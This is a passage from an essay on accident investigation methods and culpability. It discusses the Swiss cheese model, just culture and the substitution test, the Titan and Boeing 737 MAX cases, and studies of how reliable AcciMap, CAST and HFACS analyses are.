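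Inquiries into famous disasters usually have more time and money. Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012), in *Accident investigation*, complain that the common methods go back only a few steps before the front-line error. By contrast, they note, the Columbia board went back 22 years to the first shuttle launch. They also praise the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which covered the site's history before BP merged with Amoco. But deeper investigation is an improvement only if it helps prevent more accidents, and some people in the field have doubted that it does.

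### Has the pendulum swung too far?

James Reason was one of the doubters, although he had done more than almost anyone to send investigators looking for distant causes. Larouzee and Le Coze quote his 1997 remark that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote in time and place from the accident, and they regard it as the first criticism of his model. *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004), which they also quote, warned more sharply that industries were applying the model too rigidly. An investigation could then become "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders", even when the main factor was human error in the ordinary sense.

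There are good grounds for both worries. Reason had already observed that almost any accident analysis would reveal latent conditions, and that deeper investigations would concentrate on them more. But organizations without accidents may have the same conditions, a problem that also applies to Turner's inquiry reports. Suppose a country has 1,000 public pools, 900 of them have had budget cuts, and ten have a chlorine leak. Even if the cuts make no difference, about nine of the ten leaks will happen at pools with cuts. Accurate reports on those nine leaks would mention the cuts, and a reader could wrongly conclude from them that budget cuts make leaks more likely.

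Causes closer to the accident often distinguish better between safe and unsafe places. Suppose only 100 of the pools have identical couplings and eight of the ten leaks happen there. The leak rate is then 8% at those pools and about 0.2% at the others. An inspector can use this difference to decide which pools to visit first, but knowing that a pool's budget was cut is no help.

Distant conditions are also hard to change. A town can replace two couplings in a week but cannot end a recession. Even the Columbia board addressed its organizational recommendations to NASA. Tracing distant causes also takes time that a board with four railway investigators could spend on the next accident. In its preface to Hollnagel and Speziali's report, the Swedish nuclear regulator noted that the nuclear industry's usual investigation method might be too powerful and time-consuming for simple incidents.

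The warning about witch-hunts is about blame. An investigator who refuses to blame the attendant but then looks for a guilty councillor has only moved the blame to someone who was further away and may have known less about the danger. An investigator can also agree that management contributed and still think the front-line error mattered more, as the majority did in the Continental Express case.

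### The reply

A condition may cause many accidents even if it is as common at safe pools as at unsafe ones. Suppose that every pool in the country has lost its second attendant. Staffing can no longer explain why one pool had a leak and another did not, but hiring the attendants back might prevent most of the leaks. Investigators who compare pools within one country will miss any cause that all of the pools share, such as laws and national budgets.

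The main argument for going further up is that many different accidents share the same distant causes, so removing one of these causes prevents more harm than a local repair. Suppose the pools have 100 serious accidents a year, five of them caused by mixed-up hoses. New couplings can prevent five accidents at most. Extra attendants might also prevent drownings and falls, so they would prevent more accidents than the couplings if they reduced the total by more than 5%. If they reduced it by only 2%, the couplings could prevent more than twice as many and would cost far less. The argument therefore depends on the size of an effect that an investigator studying one accident cannot measure.

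Mark Young, the lead author of the 2004 warning, has since argued for looking beyond the people directly involved in an accident. He writes in *The Role of Human Factors in Transport Accident Investigation* (Young, 2024) that there are always underlying factors in the system, even when an accident seems to result directly from one person's behaviour, and that recommendations aimed at these factors have a much wider impact. His example is a near miss in north-west England in 2014, when a lookout did not warn a group of track workers that a train was coming. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found fundamental problems in the design of the lookout's task and equipment, and directed its recommendations at those.

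This example supports looking for causes beyond the lookout, but not far beyond. The design of a task is roughly as close to the accident as the couplings are at the pool, and much closer than a national budget. Young also compares upstream recommendations with training and blaming an individual, which are easy to improve on. Reason's doubt was about much more distant causes, and answering it would require showing that removing them does more good than a sensible local repair.

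### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could test distant conditions the same way as Reason's general indicators, by scoring organizations in advance and seeing which later have accidents. Kjellén's comparison of safe and unsafe companies is a start, but its main result concerned top managers, not laws or markets. To study laws and markets, researchers would need to compare countries, or follow a change in funding or inspection that a government introduces in some regions before others. If distant causes matter as much as their defenders believe, several kinds of accident should become less common in the regions that change first.

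They could also follow up recommendations. For both local and distant ones, they would need to know how many the recipients carried out, what this cost, and what happened to accident rates at the accident site and elsewhere. Distant recommendations would look much worse if most recipients ignored them, even if the causes they addressed were real.

Serious accidents are rare, which makes it difficult to test whether a policy prevents them. If a policy reduced accidents by 10%, a study comparing two equal groups of organizations would need nearly 3,000 accidents in all for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Refinery explosions are too rare to reach that number, although swimming pool accidents might eventually do so if researchers counted every injury.

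Counting minor injuries at refineries would give larger numbers but could give the wrong answer, because a policy that reduced falls might do nothing to prevent an explosion. Occupational safety is mainly about injuries such as falls, while process safety is about preventing leaks, fires and explosions. According to Dien and colleagues, the Chemical Safety Board found that BP's confusion of the two had contributed to the Texas City explosion.

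## Keeping error, rule-breaking and misconduct apart

Safety scientists distinguish between acts that contribute to an accident by asking what the person intended and knew. A list of causes can make a forgotten step and a lie look much the same. Leveson's analysis of the Walkerton outbreak includes both a health inspector who filed a report away and a manager who lied about the water. Both acts help explain the outbreak, but they call for different remedies, and few people would punish the two men equally severely.

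### Errors and violations

James Reason defined an error as a planned action that fails to achieve its purpose for reasons other than chance. Larouzee and Le Coze trace his interest in error to an afternoon in the early 1970s when he was making tea while his cat howled to be fed, and he put a spoonful of cat food into the teapot. This was a slip, in which the plan is sound but the person does the wrong thing. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person follows the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong.

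Reason later added violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. Most people who commit them mean no harm. Some violations are habits, and others happen because the equipment is unsuitable or because nobody could meet the deadline while following the rules. Sabotage is the extreme case, in which the person intends the damage.

| Unsafe act | Example | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
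| Slip | An attendant reaches for the wrong one of two identical inlets | Couplings of different shapes |
| Lapse | A maintenance worker forgets to reopen a valve | A checklist, or a light that shows the valve's real position |
| Mistake | A pilot types "R" for a beacon that the computer lists differently | Charts that match the computer |
| Routine violation | Staff invent chlorine readings for years | Automatic monitors, and inspectors who read the records |
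| Violation forced by circumstances | A mechanic improvises a tool because the workshop lacks the proper one | Buying the tool |
| Sabotage | A worker damages a machine on purpose | Security measures and prosecution |

Punishment can deter only what people choose to do, so it does little to prevent slips and lapses. Training does little for someone who knows the rule and ignores it. A single case can involve both error and rule-breaking. Walkerton's operators deliberately broke the rule on testing, partly because they mistakenly believed the untreated water was safe, and punishing them would not have corrected that belief in anyone else.

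### Just culture and the substitution test

Calling an act a violation does not settle whether the person deserves punishment, since, as Rasmussen observed, nobody follows every instruction to the letter. Reason's answer was a "just culture", in which people can report their errors safely and everyone knows which acts remain punishable. In his 1997 book he set out questions for deciding how culpable someone is. In outline, they are:

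1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it was sabotage.
2. Had the person been drinking or taking drugs without a medical reason?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, clear and workable, the violation may have been reckless. If not, the organization helped to produce it.
4. Would a comparable person have done the same in the same circumstances? If not, and if the person had adequate training and experience, the error may have been negligent.
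5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? This does not make the latest error blameworthy, but it may be a reason for retraining or a different job.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason credited to Neil Johnston, a specialist in aviation psychology. An investigator can ask the person's colleagues whether they could be sure of acting differently, given only what the person knew at the time. If they could not be sure, punishing the person is unlikely to make the next person behave any better.

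The assistant bosuns of the Pride and the Herald come unusually close to a real substitution, since two different men made the same error of sleeping when they should have shut the doors. But on thousands of other crossings the man on duty shut them. The substitution test does not specify whether the verdict depends on what a comparable person might have done or on what he usually would have done, so an investigator can reach either verdict.

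The choice of comparison matters just as much. A colleague of the Walkerton operators would probably have skipped the chlorine test too, whereas a competent operator from another town might not have. If investigators consult only the person's own workmates, they may excuse a bad habit because everyone in the group shares it. Reason's third question is a partial safeguard, because investigators can still use it to identify people who, like Walkerton's operators, know they are breaking the rules.

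### Applying the tests to executives

These questions suit a nurse or a pilot better than a chief executive. Hundreds of pilots fly the same aircraft under the same manual, but a company has one chief executive and no manual for setting the maintenance budget, so the question about breaking procedures often has no clear answer. An executive also usually has weeks to decide and can ask for advice. Above all, executives control many of the circumstances that would excuse other people, so a lack of time that excuses a mechanic is a weaker defence for the person who set the timetable.

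The substitution test can still help if investigators choose the comparison well. Comparing the Townsend managers who laughed at the request for a door light with one another would excuse them all. Investigators would learn more by asking what a careful manager at another ferry company would have done with the same request and budget. Reasonable managers would have disagreed on many decisions about money. Concealment is easier to judge, because an executive who hides a bad test result can seldom claim that any competent colleague would have done the same.

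### Two complaints about blame

Dominic Cooper, who writes about workplace safety, complains that many practitioners now want to remove culpability from investigations. He says they believe that the system compels every error and that a person can never be at fault, a view he attributes largely to Rasmussen's influence. Cooper thinks that errors can be causes as well as consequences, and that people sometimes simply choose to take a short cut.

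A comment below Cooper's article describes a worker who climbed a ten-foot fence, past warning signs and interlocked gates, to clear a blockage. An investigator should still find out how often the machine jammed and how long a proper shutdown took. The answers might explain why the climb was tempting without showing that the worker had to make it. Cooper is right about this, but the point counts against only the most extreme systemic accounts. Vaughan's conclusion that NASA's managers did not knowingly gamble with lives, for instance, applied to one case and left open whether other managers do.

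In *Just Culture* (2007), Sidney Dekker argues that people who expect punishment keep quiet about their errors, which deprives the organization of information it needs to prevent the next accident. He also doubts that there is a natural line between honest error and culpable conduct, and thinks that who has the power to draw the line matters more than where it falls.

Experience in Denmark supports his first point. In 2001 the country passed a law protecting air traffic controllers who promptly reported their own errors, and the number of reports rose steeply. More reports do not prove that flying became safer, but people can only learn from incidents they know about. The law did not protect sabotage, or negligence due to drink or drugs, so Denmark encouraged reporting while still allowing controllers to be held culpable for those acts.

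Dekker's argument for leniency is strongest for people who would volunteer what they know if they did not fear punishment. It is weaker for someone already deceiving a regulator, since a promise of fair treatment is unlikely to make them confess.

### Why investigators and courts work apart

Civil aviation deals with this conflict by giving the two jobs to different institutions. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an accident investigation. Investigators are not meant to apportion blame or liability, and they must work separately from any court case or disciplinary proceeding that does.

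Safety investigations are kept separate from prosecutions mainly because investigators need candour. A mechanic who might go to prison has good reason to say nothing, and criminal law usually gives him the right to silence, but an investigator needs him to describe exactly what he did. Investigations and prosecutions also need different levels of proof. An investigator can recommend a better handover form because a poor one probably contributed to a crash, but a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

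Safety investigations are never completely separate from legal ones, because both need the same wreckage, recordings and witnesses. Under Annex 13, states must keep interviews and cockpit voice recordings confidential unless they decide that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations, so witnesses cannot be sure their statements will stay private. Prosecutors and grieving families can also read the published report. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, but the public may still treat "probable cause" as a finding of blame.

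### The Titan submersible

Marine investigators in the United States separate the two jobs less strictly. On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was the founder and chief executive of its operator, OceanGate. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) identifies the company's failure to follow established engineering practice for safety, testing and maintenance as the main cause.

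Some of what the Coast Guard found looks like error. The hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends, with sensors that recorded strain and noise. After Titan's 80th dive, in 2022, the strain readings changed markedly. OceanGate plotted them against time instead of depth, which hid the change, and nobody at the company had the expertise to interpret them. The company then left Titan uncovered in a Newfoundland car park for over six months, including most of the winter, although it had been quoted $1,750 for a cover.

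Other findings concern dishonesty. Rush claimed large safety margins that did not exist and exaggerated the number of test dives. OceanGate called its paying passengers "mission specialists" to avoid the rules for passenger vessels. According to WZID's *Titan sub disaster was caused by weak safety and oversight*, a Coast Guard Reserve officer whom OceanGate had hired told Rush in 2017 that the planned dives would be illegal. The company also fired senior staff and used the threat of dismissal to discourage others from raising concerns, so those who kept quiet feared being punished for warnings rather than for errors.

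The board found that Rush's negligence contributed to the deaths of the other four. According to the BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report*, the investigators would have recommended referring him to the Department of Justice if he had survived.

Rush was aboard Titan, so he almost certainly did not expect the hull to fail that day. *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws* (Fatimah, 2025) reports a separate NTSB finding that OceanGate did not know Titan was damaged. But Rush had overridden or lost the people who could have told him, including a director of engineering who had once persuaded him to stop diving with an earlier hull. His ignorance of the damage rules out sabotage but is a poor defence against a charge of recklessness. He also does badly on the substitution test, because other operators followed the established practices he avoided,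 and the Coast Guard credits those practices with their strong safety record.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada described the same company in very different language. Its *Findings from TSB investigation M23A0169* (2026) state that OceanGate's structure and composition, along with "power dynamics, social and psychological factors", hindered the company's management of risk. They do not name Rush, but they add that Canada's approach to oversight had allowed Titan to operate without any independent check.

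This kind of explanation is useful because the weaknesses in oversight remained after Rush's death. Another company could exploit them, and prosecuting Rush would not have fixed them. The Coast Guard similarly criticized its own country's workplace safety regulator for not promptly investigating a whistleblower's complaint in 2018. But "power dynamics" is a very mild term for firing people who object, and someone who read only the Canadian findings would not learn that Rush had misled his passengers.

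Federal law bars the use of the American report as evidence in civil lawsuits, so the families of the dead cannot rely on its finding of negligence and would have to prove it again.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor activated it repeatedly.

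In the narrower criminal case, Boeing admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) that two of its technical pilots had deceived the part of the FAA that decides how much training airline pilots need. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, and most of the rest went to airlines.

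Prosecutors took the $243.6 million figure from Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding full simulator training. The deception therefore benefited the company financially, whoever knew about it. But the agreement stated that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. Michigan Public reported that Boeing also played down its corporate responsibility and blamed the two pilots. Prosecutors later tried one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

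A systemic analysis can explain why half-truths from two Boeing pilots could do so much damage. It would cover the reliance on one sensor, the commercial reasons for avoiding simulator training, and poor communication within the FAA. Other Boeing staff had told different FAA officials about MCAS's expanded role, but the group responsible for training made its decision without that information. The FAA has good reason to improve its internal communication, which might have exposed the deception, but the pilots' statements would have been just as misleading.

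The legal account, by contrast, had gaps on the engineering side. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS, which was the relevant link in a case about withheld information. An engineer who read only that explanation would improve the training but not fix MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

The prosecution lasted more than five years:

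- In May 2024 the Justice Department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records.
- The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) replaced the plea. Boeing accepted a second penalty of $243.6 million, $444.5 million more for the victims' families, and at least $455 million of spending on compliance, quality and safety.
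- O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although FlightGlobal quotes him as agreeing with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He concluded that he had no legal basis for refusing.
- The Fifth Circuit turned down the families' petitions in March 2026 and, according to Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, refused to rehear them in May.

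The criminal case ended without a conviction, but civil claims have continued. In August, a Chicago jury awarded US$29 million in damages to relatives of a United Nations employee who died in the 737 Max crash in Ethiopia (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026).

Many of the changes in these agreements could have come from a safety investigation. By 2021 Boeing had created a safety committee on its board and made its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the business units. The 2025 agreement requires it to connect its ethics programme with its safety and quality programmes. These reforms may well be good, but they do not establish who knew what. The Texas Lawbook reports that Judge O'Connor called the government's talk of litigation risk "unserious", because the government already had a signed confession from Boeing. The Standard's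 *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case* also quotes his objection that Boeing would repair its "dangerous culture" with a consultant of its own choosing.

### Deliberate attack

The deceptions at OceanGate and Boeing made accidents more likely, but nobody involved wanted a disaster, as an attacker would. In the earlier example of four defences and a budget cut, a random hazard got through about once in 16,000 times. An attacker who knows about the cut can wait for it. If the defences are as weak against him as against accidents, he will then succeed one time in 16.

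Measures against attack can also create new hazards. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The crash was a crime, but the co-pilot's intention did not explain why he was still on duty. Safety investigators therefore examined how he had kept flying despite a serious mental illness, and what his doctors could have reported.

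Nancy Leveson and the security researcher William Young therefore extended STPA, her method for finding hazards in advance, to cover attacks, and called the new version STPA-Sec. The analyst now also considers whether someone could cause an unsafe command by falsifying a sensor reading or sending the command on purpose. For many designs, it makes little difference whether the cause is accidental or deliberate. For example, an interlock that prevents a reactor from adding catalyst unless cooling water is flowing gives some protection against both a careless programmer and a hostile one, provided that the hostile one cannot disable it.

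Safety and security overlap only partly. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* points out that the method leaves out security problems that do not affect safety, such as the theft of confidential data. The two fields also disagree about publishing weaknesses. Safety investigators publish them so that everyone with the same equipment can correct them, but attackers can use the same reports until the corrections are made.

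## What tests of the methods have found

Two investigators who apply the same method to the same accident should reach much the same findings. If they don't, the lessons a company learns will depend on whom it hired. In this research, "reliability" means agreement between analysts, or between one analyst's results at two times, and "validity" means agreement with a standard set by experts.

Agreement among analysts, or between analysts and their teachers, does not show that a cause is real or that removing it would prevent accidents. Analysts who have all learned that flawed management is almost always present may agree and still be wrong about a particular case. Low agreement is informative, though, because when two analysts contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

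### Comparing a few analyses

Kate Branford tested AcciMap, Rasmussen's diagram of causes arranged by level, in a thesis for the Australian National University. She wrote guidelines for the method and had several participants analyse the same accident separately. Their results differed from one another and from those of AcciMap experts. Some of the differences were trivial, and changes to the procedure could have removed others. But several affected what the analysis meant or what might follow from it. Branford thought these were arguably unavoidable because they arose where the method depends on the analyst's judgement.

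Other researchers have compared existing analyses. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the 2014 capsizing of the South Korean ferry Sewol, which killed 304 people. Two used AcciMap and two used STAMP. The causes in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38%. Between the methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. Filho and his co-authors call this last figure validity, but it measures agreement between methods, not agreement with experts. It may also exaggerate the disagreement, because an AcciMap lists decisions and events while STAMP lists failures of control, so the same fact can look different in each.

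These percentages rest on only one pair of analyses per method. The three researchers' earlier paper, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (2017), appears to cover the same four analyses and puts the overlap at 61% for STAMP and 31% for AcciMap. The overlap also depends on which differently worded causes are counted as the same, and that judgment is open to dispute. The analysts may also have disagreed because they used different sources. *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2019), a review of published analyses, lists two AcciMaps of the Sewol accident, one based on a report by South Korea's audit board and the other on a report by its maritime safety tribunal.

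Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, applied different methods to the same source. They chose the derailment of an express train at Grayrigg, in north-west England, on 23 February 2007, which killed one passenger and seriously injured 30 others. The train derailed at a set of points, the movable rails that divert trains from one track to another, after the bars connecting those rails had failed one by one. Five days earlier, a local manager who had volunteered to combine a routine track check with an inspection of his own forgot to look at the points. Staff then recorded the inspection as complete. The official investigators also found that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, did not fully understand how to maintain points of this kind.

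Underwood and Waterson analysed the official report with AcciMap, STAMP and an Australian investigation model based on Reason's Swiss cheese model. They concluded that all three covered the wider system, and that STAMP expressed systems theory more clearly but the other two gave more concise diagrams. This is evidence against the claim that Reason's model can produce only a chain of events. The comparison provides little evidence about the methods' reliability, because Underwood did the analysis himself and Waterson repeated it with only one of the three, as Underwood (2013) explains in his thesis, *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*. For the same thesis, six trainee investigators tried STAMP on evidence they had gathered in a simulated investigation. STAMP did not meet their needs for ease of use or clear diagrams.

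*Systems-based accident analysis methods* (2012) applied AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to the drowning of six students and their teacher in a New Zealand gorge. A different analyst used each method, so nobody can tell whether a difference in the results came from the method or the analyst.

### Thirty analysts and one crash

An Australian and British team ran larger experiments on AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet. AcciNet is a newer method in which the analyst attaches causes to a network of the tasks a system has to perform. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) tested the methods' validity, and the team's *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) used the same procedure to test their reliability.

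The participants were researchers and practitioners in safety or a related field. At one-day workshops in Queensland in October 2020, they learned each method, practised it on the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster, and then had an hour to apply it alone to a new case, the 2018 crash in Arizona in which one of Uber's automated cars killed a pedestrian. They did it all again four weeks later. Of the 43 people who came to the first workshop, 30 provided complete results.

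The researchers gave the participants a list of factors that had contributed to the crash, so the participants did not have to identify them. For AcciMap, participants sorted 37 factors into eight levels and drew links between the factors. For CAST, they matched 17 factors to the commands and feedback in a ready-made control structure and then classified each failure. For AcciNet, they matched 35 factors to 19 tasks and classified those.

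To measure agreement, the researchers used signal detection theory, which has its roots in work on radar. They treated one analysis as a prediction of another and sorted the results into four groups:

- A hit (H) is a choice that appears in both analyses.
- A false alarm (FA) appears only in the first analysis.
- A miss (M) appears only in the second.
- A correct rejection (CR) is an option that neither analyst chose.

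The hit rate is H/(H + M) and the false alarm rate is FA/(FA + CR). A single figure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, combines all four counts:

(H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

It is 1 if the two analyses are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers regarded 0.8 as acceptable.

Suppose two people place 21 of the 37 AcciMap factors at the same level, which gives 21 hits. For each of the other 16 factors, the first person's choice is a false alarm and the second person's is a miss. Each hit also adds seven correct rejections, one for each level that both people ruled out, for a total of 147. The hit rate is 21/37, or 57%, and the false alarm rate is 16/163, or 10%. The coefficient is 0.47. When both people make the same number of choices, as here, it equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate.

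These rates match the medians the team found for this step. The false alarm rate was low throughout, but a low rate is easy to achieve when neither analyst would pick most of the options, so the hit rate is more informative.

The overall coefficients were well short of 0.8:

| Method | Agreement with one's own earlier analysis (mean, 30 people) | Agreement with other analysts (median, 10 people) |
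|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The worst results were for AcciMap's links. When people repeated the exercise, they put 76% of the factors at the same level as before, but only 36% of the links they drew matched links in their own first diagram. Between different people, only 27% of links matched. This matters a great deal for organizational causes because AcciMap uses links to show what caused what. Two analysts may agree that a company cut its safety staff, but if only one draws a link from the cut to the crash, they disagree about whether the cut was a cause.

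Analysts agreed with each other most when they used CAST, and the team recommends it to people who work alone or in small groups. I would not put much weight on its lead. CAST's users had fewer than half as many factors to consider, drew no links, and were given a control structure that somebody else had built. The team expected less agreement if participants had built their own. The statistical test also makes the lead look more certain than it is, because the 90 comparisons for each method came from only ten people, each of whom took part in 18 of them.

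It is also odd that CAST's users agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with their own earlier results. This may be partly because the team picked ten people with several years' experience for the comparison between analysts and used only their second attempts, made after they had been trained twice.

The validity test gave similar results. Hulme and colleagues compared the participants' analyses with an expert analysis and found a weak to moderate correlation for all three methods, which they judged unsatisfactory. But most participants were new to the methods. In the reliability test, only two of the 30 rated their knowledge of CAST as medium or high, and eight did so for AcciMap. Experienced investigators who worked in teams for months might agree much more closely, but they would also have to identify the contributory factors themselves from wreckage and witness accounts,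 which would give them far more to disagree about.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes an experiment by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) in which three teams made AcciMaps of the same healthcare incident. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links. They were less consistent about organizational factors, which include management decisions, than about the actions of the people involved.

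### Agreement on HFACS categories

HFACS should be easier to apply consistently, because the coder chooses from a fixed list of categories. Researchers often report the result as kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement matters for rare categories. If two coders each assign "inadequate supervision" to a random 10% of accidents, they will agree on 82% of the accidents, mostly because both left the category out. An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5.

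Li and Harris (2006) applied HFACS to 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. Two coders agreed on between 72% and 96% of the accidents, depending on the category, and kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83. Kappa was above 0.6, a common threshold for substantial agreement, in 14 of the 18 categories. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) studied a version that the Australian military had adapted and found that people coding incidents did not agree with one another, or with their own earlier coding, often enough for the results to be dependable.

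These findings need not conflict. Two coders on one research project can train together and agree on what each category means, while staff spread across a large organization may each develop their own habits. Anyone who wants to pool codes from many bases or companies therefore needs to test the staff who will do the coding.

Agreement on categories also does not show that one category leads to another. In Hulme and colleagues' review, 26 of the 43 HFACS studies examined how factors or categories were related, such as whether poor supervision tends to occur with pilots' errors. A coder who believes that poor supervision causes errors will look harder for it whenever there is an error, which would create the same pattern.

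### Why most of the factors are near the bottom

The review covered 73 studies published up to July 2018: 43 used HFACS, 20 used AcciMap, six used STAMP and CAST, and four used FRAM, Hollnagel's method for tracing how ordinary variations in work combine. Analysts tended to find more factors close to the accident than at higher levels of the system, whether they used AcciMap, HFACS or CAST. In the 16 AcciMap studies with comparable levels, the average analysis had 13.4 factors at the level of physical processes and people's actions, and 3.2 at the level of government.

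Hulme and colleagues think this may reflect the information that analysts had, rather than show that accidents mostly begin near the front line. Most analysts worked from official reports, and they could not put a ministry's decision on the diagram if the investigators had never asked about it. Most of the causes in the Scandinavian railway reports described earlier concerned equipment and staff, so an AcciMap of one of those accidents would start with the same imbalance.

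The studies in the review differ widely in how many factors they place at the top two levels, which cover government and regulators. An AcciMap of Britain's epidemic of mad cow disease had 23 of its 46 factors there, while the AcciMap of Grayrigg had one of 56. The first drew partly on a public inquiry and the second on a report by a railway accident board, which fits the explanation about data. But the subjects also differ, since governments make many more decisions about an epidemic in the food supply than about a particular set of railway points. The Grayrigg investigators had also looked at the work of regulatory inspectors, so the data included some information about the upper levels.

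Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving one group of analysts the official accident report and a second group the same report plus the regulator's files and the relevant budget papers. If the second group found many more higher-level factors, much of the usual imbalance would be due to the data. *An analysis of systemic incident investigation methodologies* notes that recent work on Australian construction accidents still paid little attention to higher-level factors and left out regulation.

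The number of factors, like the number of sentences in the railway reports, is only a crude guide to importance. Hulme and colleagues suggest that addressing upstream factors could arguably make some of the greatest differences, but their review contains no accident rates to confirm this.

### Does acting on the findings prevent accidents?

None of the tests above examined what happened after someone acted on an analysis. *Designing System Reforms*, an article about turning incident analyses into preventive measures, notes that studies using these methods have focused on how accidents happen rather than how to prevent them.

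Few studies have comparison groups, and without one it is easy to mistake a chance fall in accidents for an effect of reform. Suppose that 1,000 identical plants each have a 10% chance of an accident every year. About 100 of them have one in the first year, and all 100 reform their management. In the second year, about ten of the reformed plants have another accident. Accidents at these plants have fallen by about 90%, even if the reforms did nothing, because the plants were selected for having had an accident in the first year.

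The best evidence concerns government inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplaces in California, where the safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not chosen. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The random choice rules out the problem in the example above. The study is good evidence that a regulator, two levels above the workers, can affect how many of them get hurt, and therefore that cutting inspections can be an organizational cause of injuries. But inspectors mostly look for specific hazards and broken rules, and the injuries were ordinary ones, so the study does not show that reforming a company's culture prevents explosions.

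The evidence on management itself is weaker. Robson and colleagues (2007) reviewed studies of formal systems for managing safety at work and found generally favourable results, but judged the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against such systems. *Criterion-related validity of the cultural web when assessing safety culture* (2019) reports that one organization's scores on a tool for assessing safety culture correlated with its rate of recordable incidents, with coefficients of 0.49 and 0.42 for two sets of topics. Because nobody changed the culture and measured the effect, the correlation cannot establish whether a poor culture led to the incidents or a run of incidents lowered people's opinion of the culture.

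There is fair evidence that outside pressure on employers reduces everyday injuries, but hardly any direct evidence that carrying out the organizational recommendations of a disaster inquiry makes another disaster less likely. The recommendations may well have that effect, but the case for it rests mainly on the reasoning behind them, which is sound for many of them.

### Hindsight and the missing comparison

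Analysts know the outcome of an accident, and this affects how they judge the events that led to it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them the outcome, giving different people different versions. Those who were told an outcome thought it had been more likely than people who were not, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

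The effect extends to judgements of competence. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the anaesthetic care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. They prepared two versions of each case, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of ratings of "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when they changed the harm from temporary to permanent.

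Judgements about managers are probably at least as vulnerable to hindsight. A manager may have received hundreds of warnings in a year, but the investigator reads the one that came true. Reliability tests cannot detect this problem because every analyst in them knows the outcome. If hindsight pushes the analysts in the same direction, it will increase their agreement. Comparing their findings with an expert standard does not help either, because the experts also know the outcome.

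Like Turner's inquiry reports, most of these analyses cover only accidents. *A systemic approach to accident prevention*, for example, applied STAMP to reports on major accidents in five Chinese industries and looked for combinations of control failures associated with more severe accidents. Such a study can compare accidents of different severity, but it can't compare companies that had accidents with companies that didn't.

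Safety researchers could borrow the case-control study, a standard method in medical research. For each plant that had an explosion, they would choose a similar plant that did not, and collect the same records from both for the years before the explosion. They would remove anything that revealed the outcome and ask analysts to list the organizational weaknesses at each plant. If the analysts found ignored warnings and underfunded maintenance about equally often in both groups, those findings would be of little use for telling dangerous plants from safe ones. The main obstacle is access to records. Investigators can usually demand a company's internal memos after an explosion, but a company that has never had one has little reason to hand over its own.

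## Accident analysis applied to AI developers

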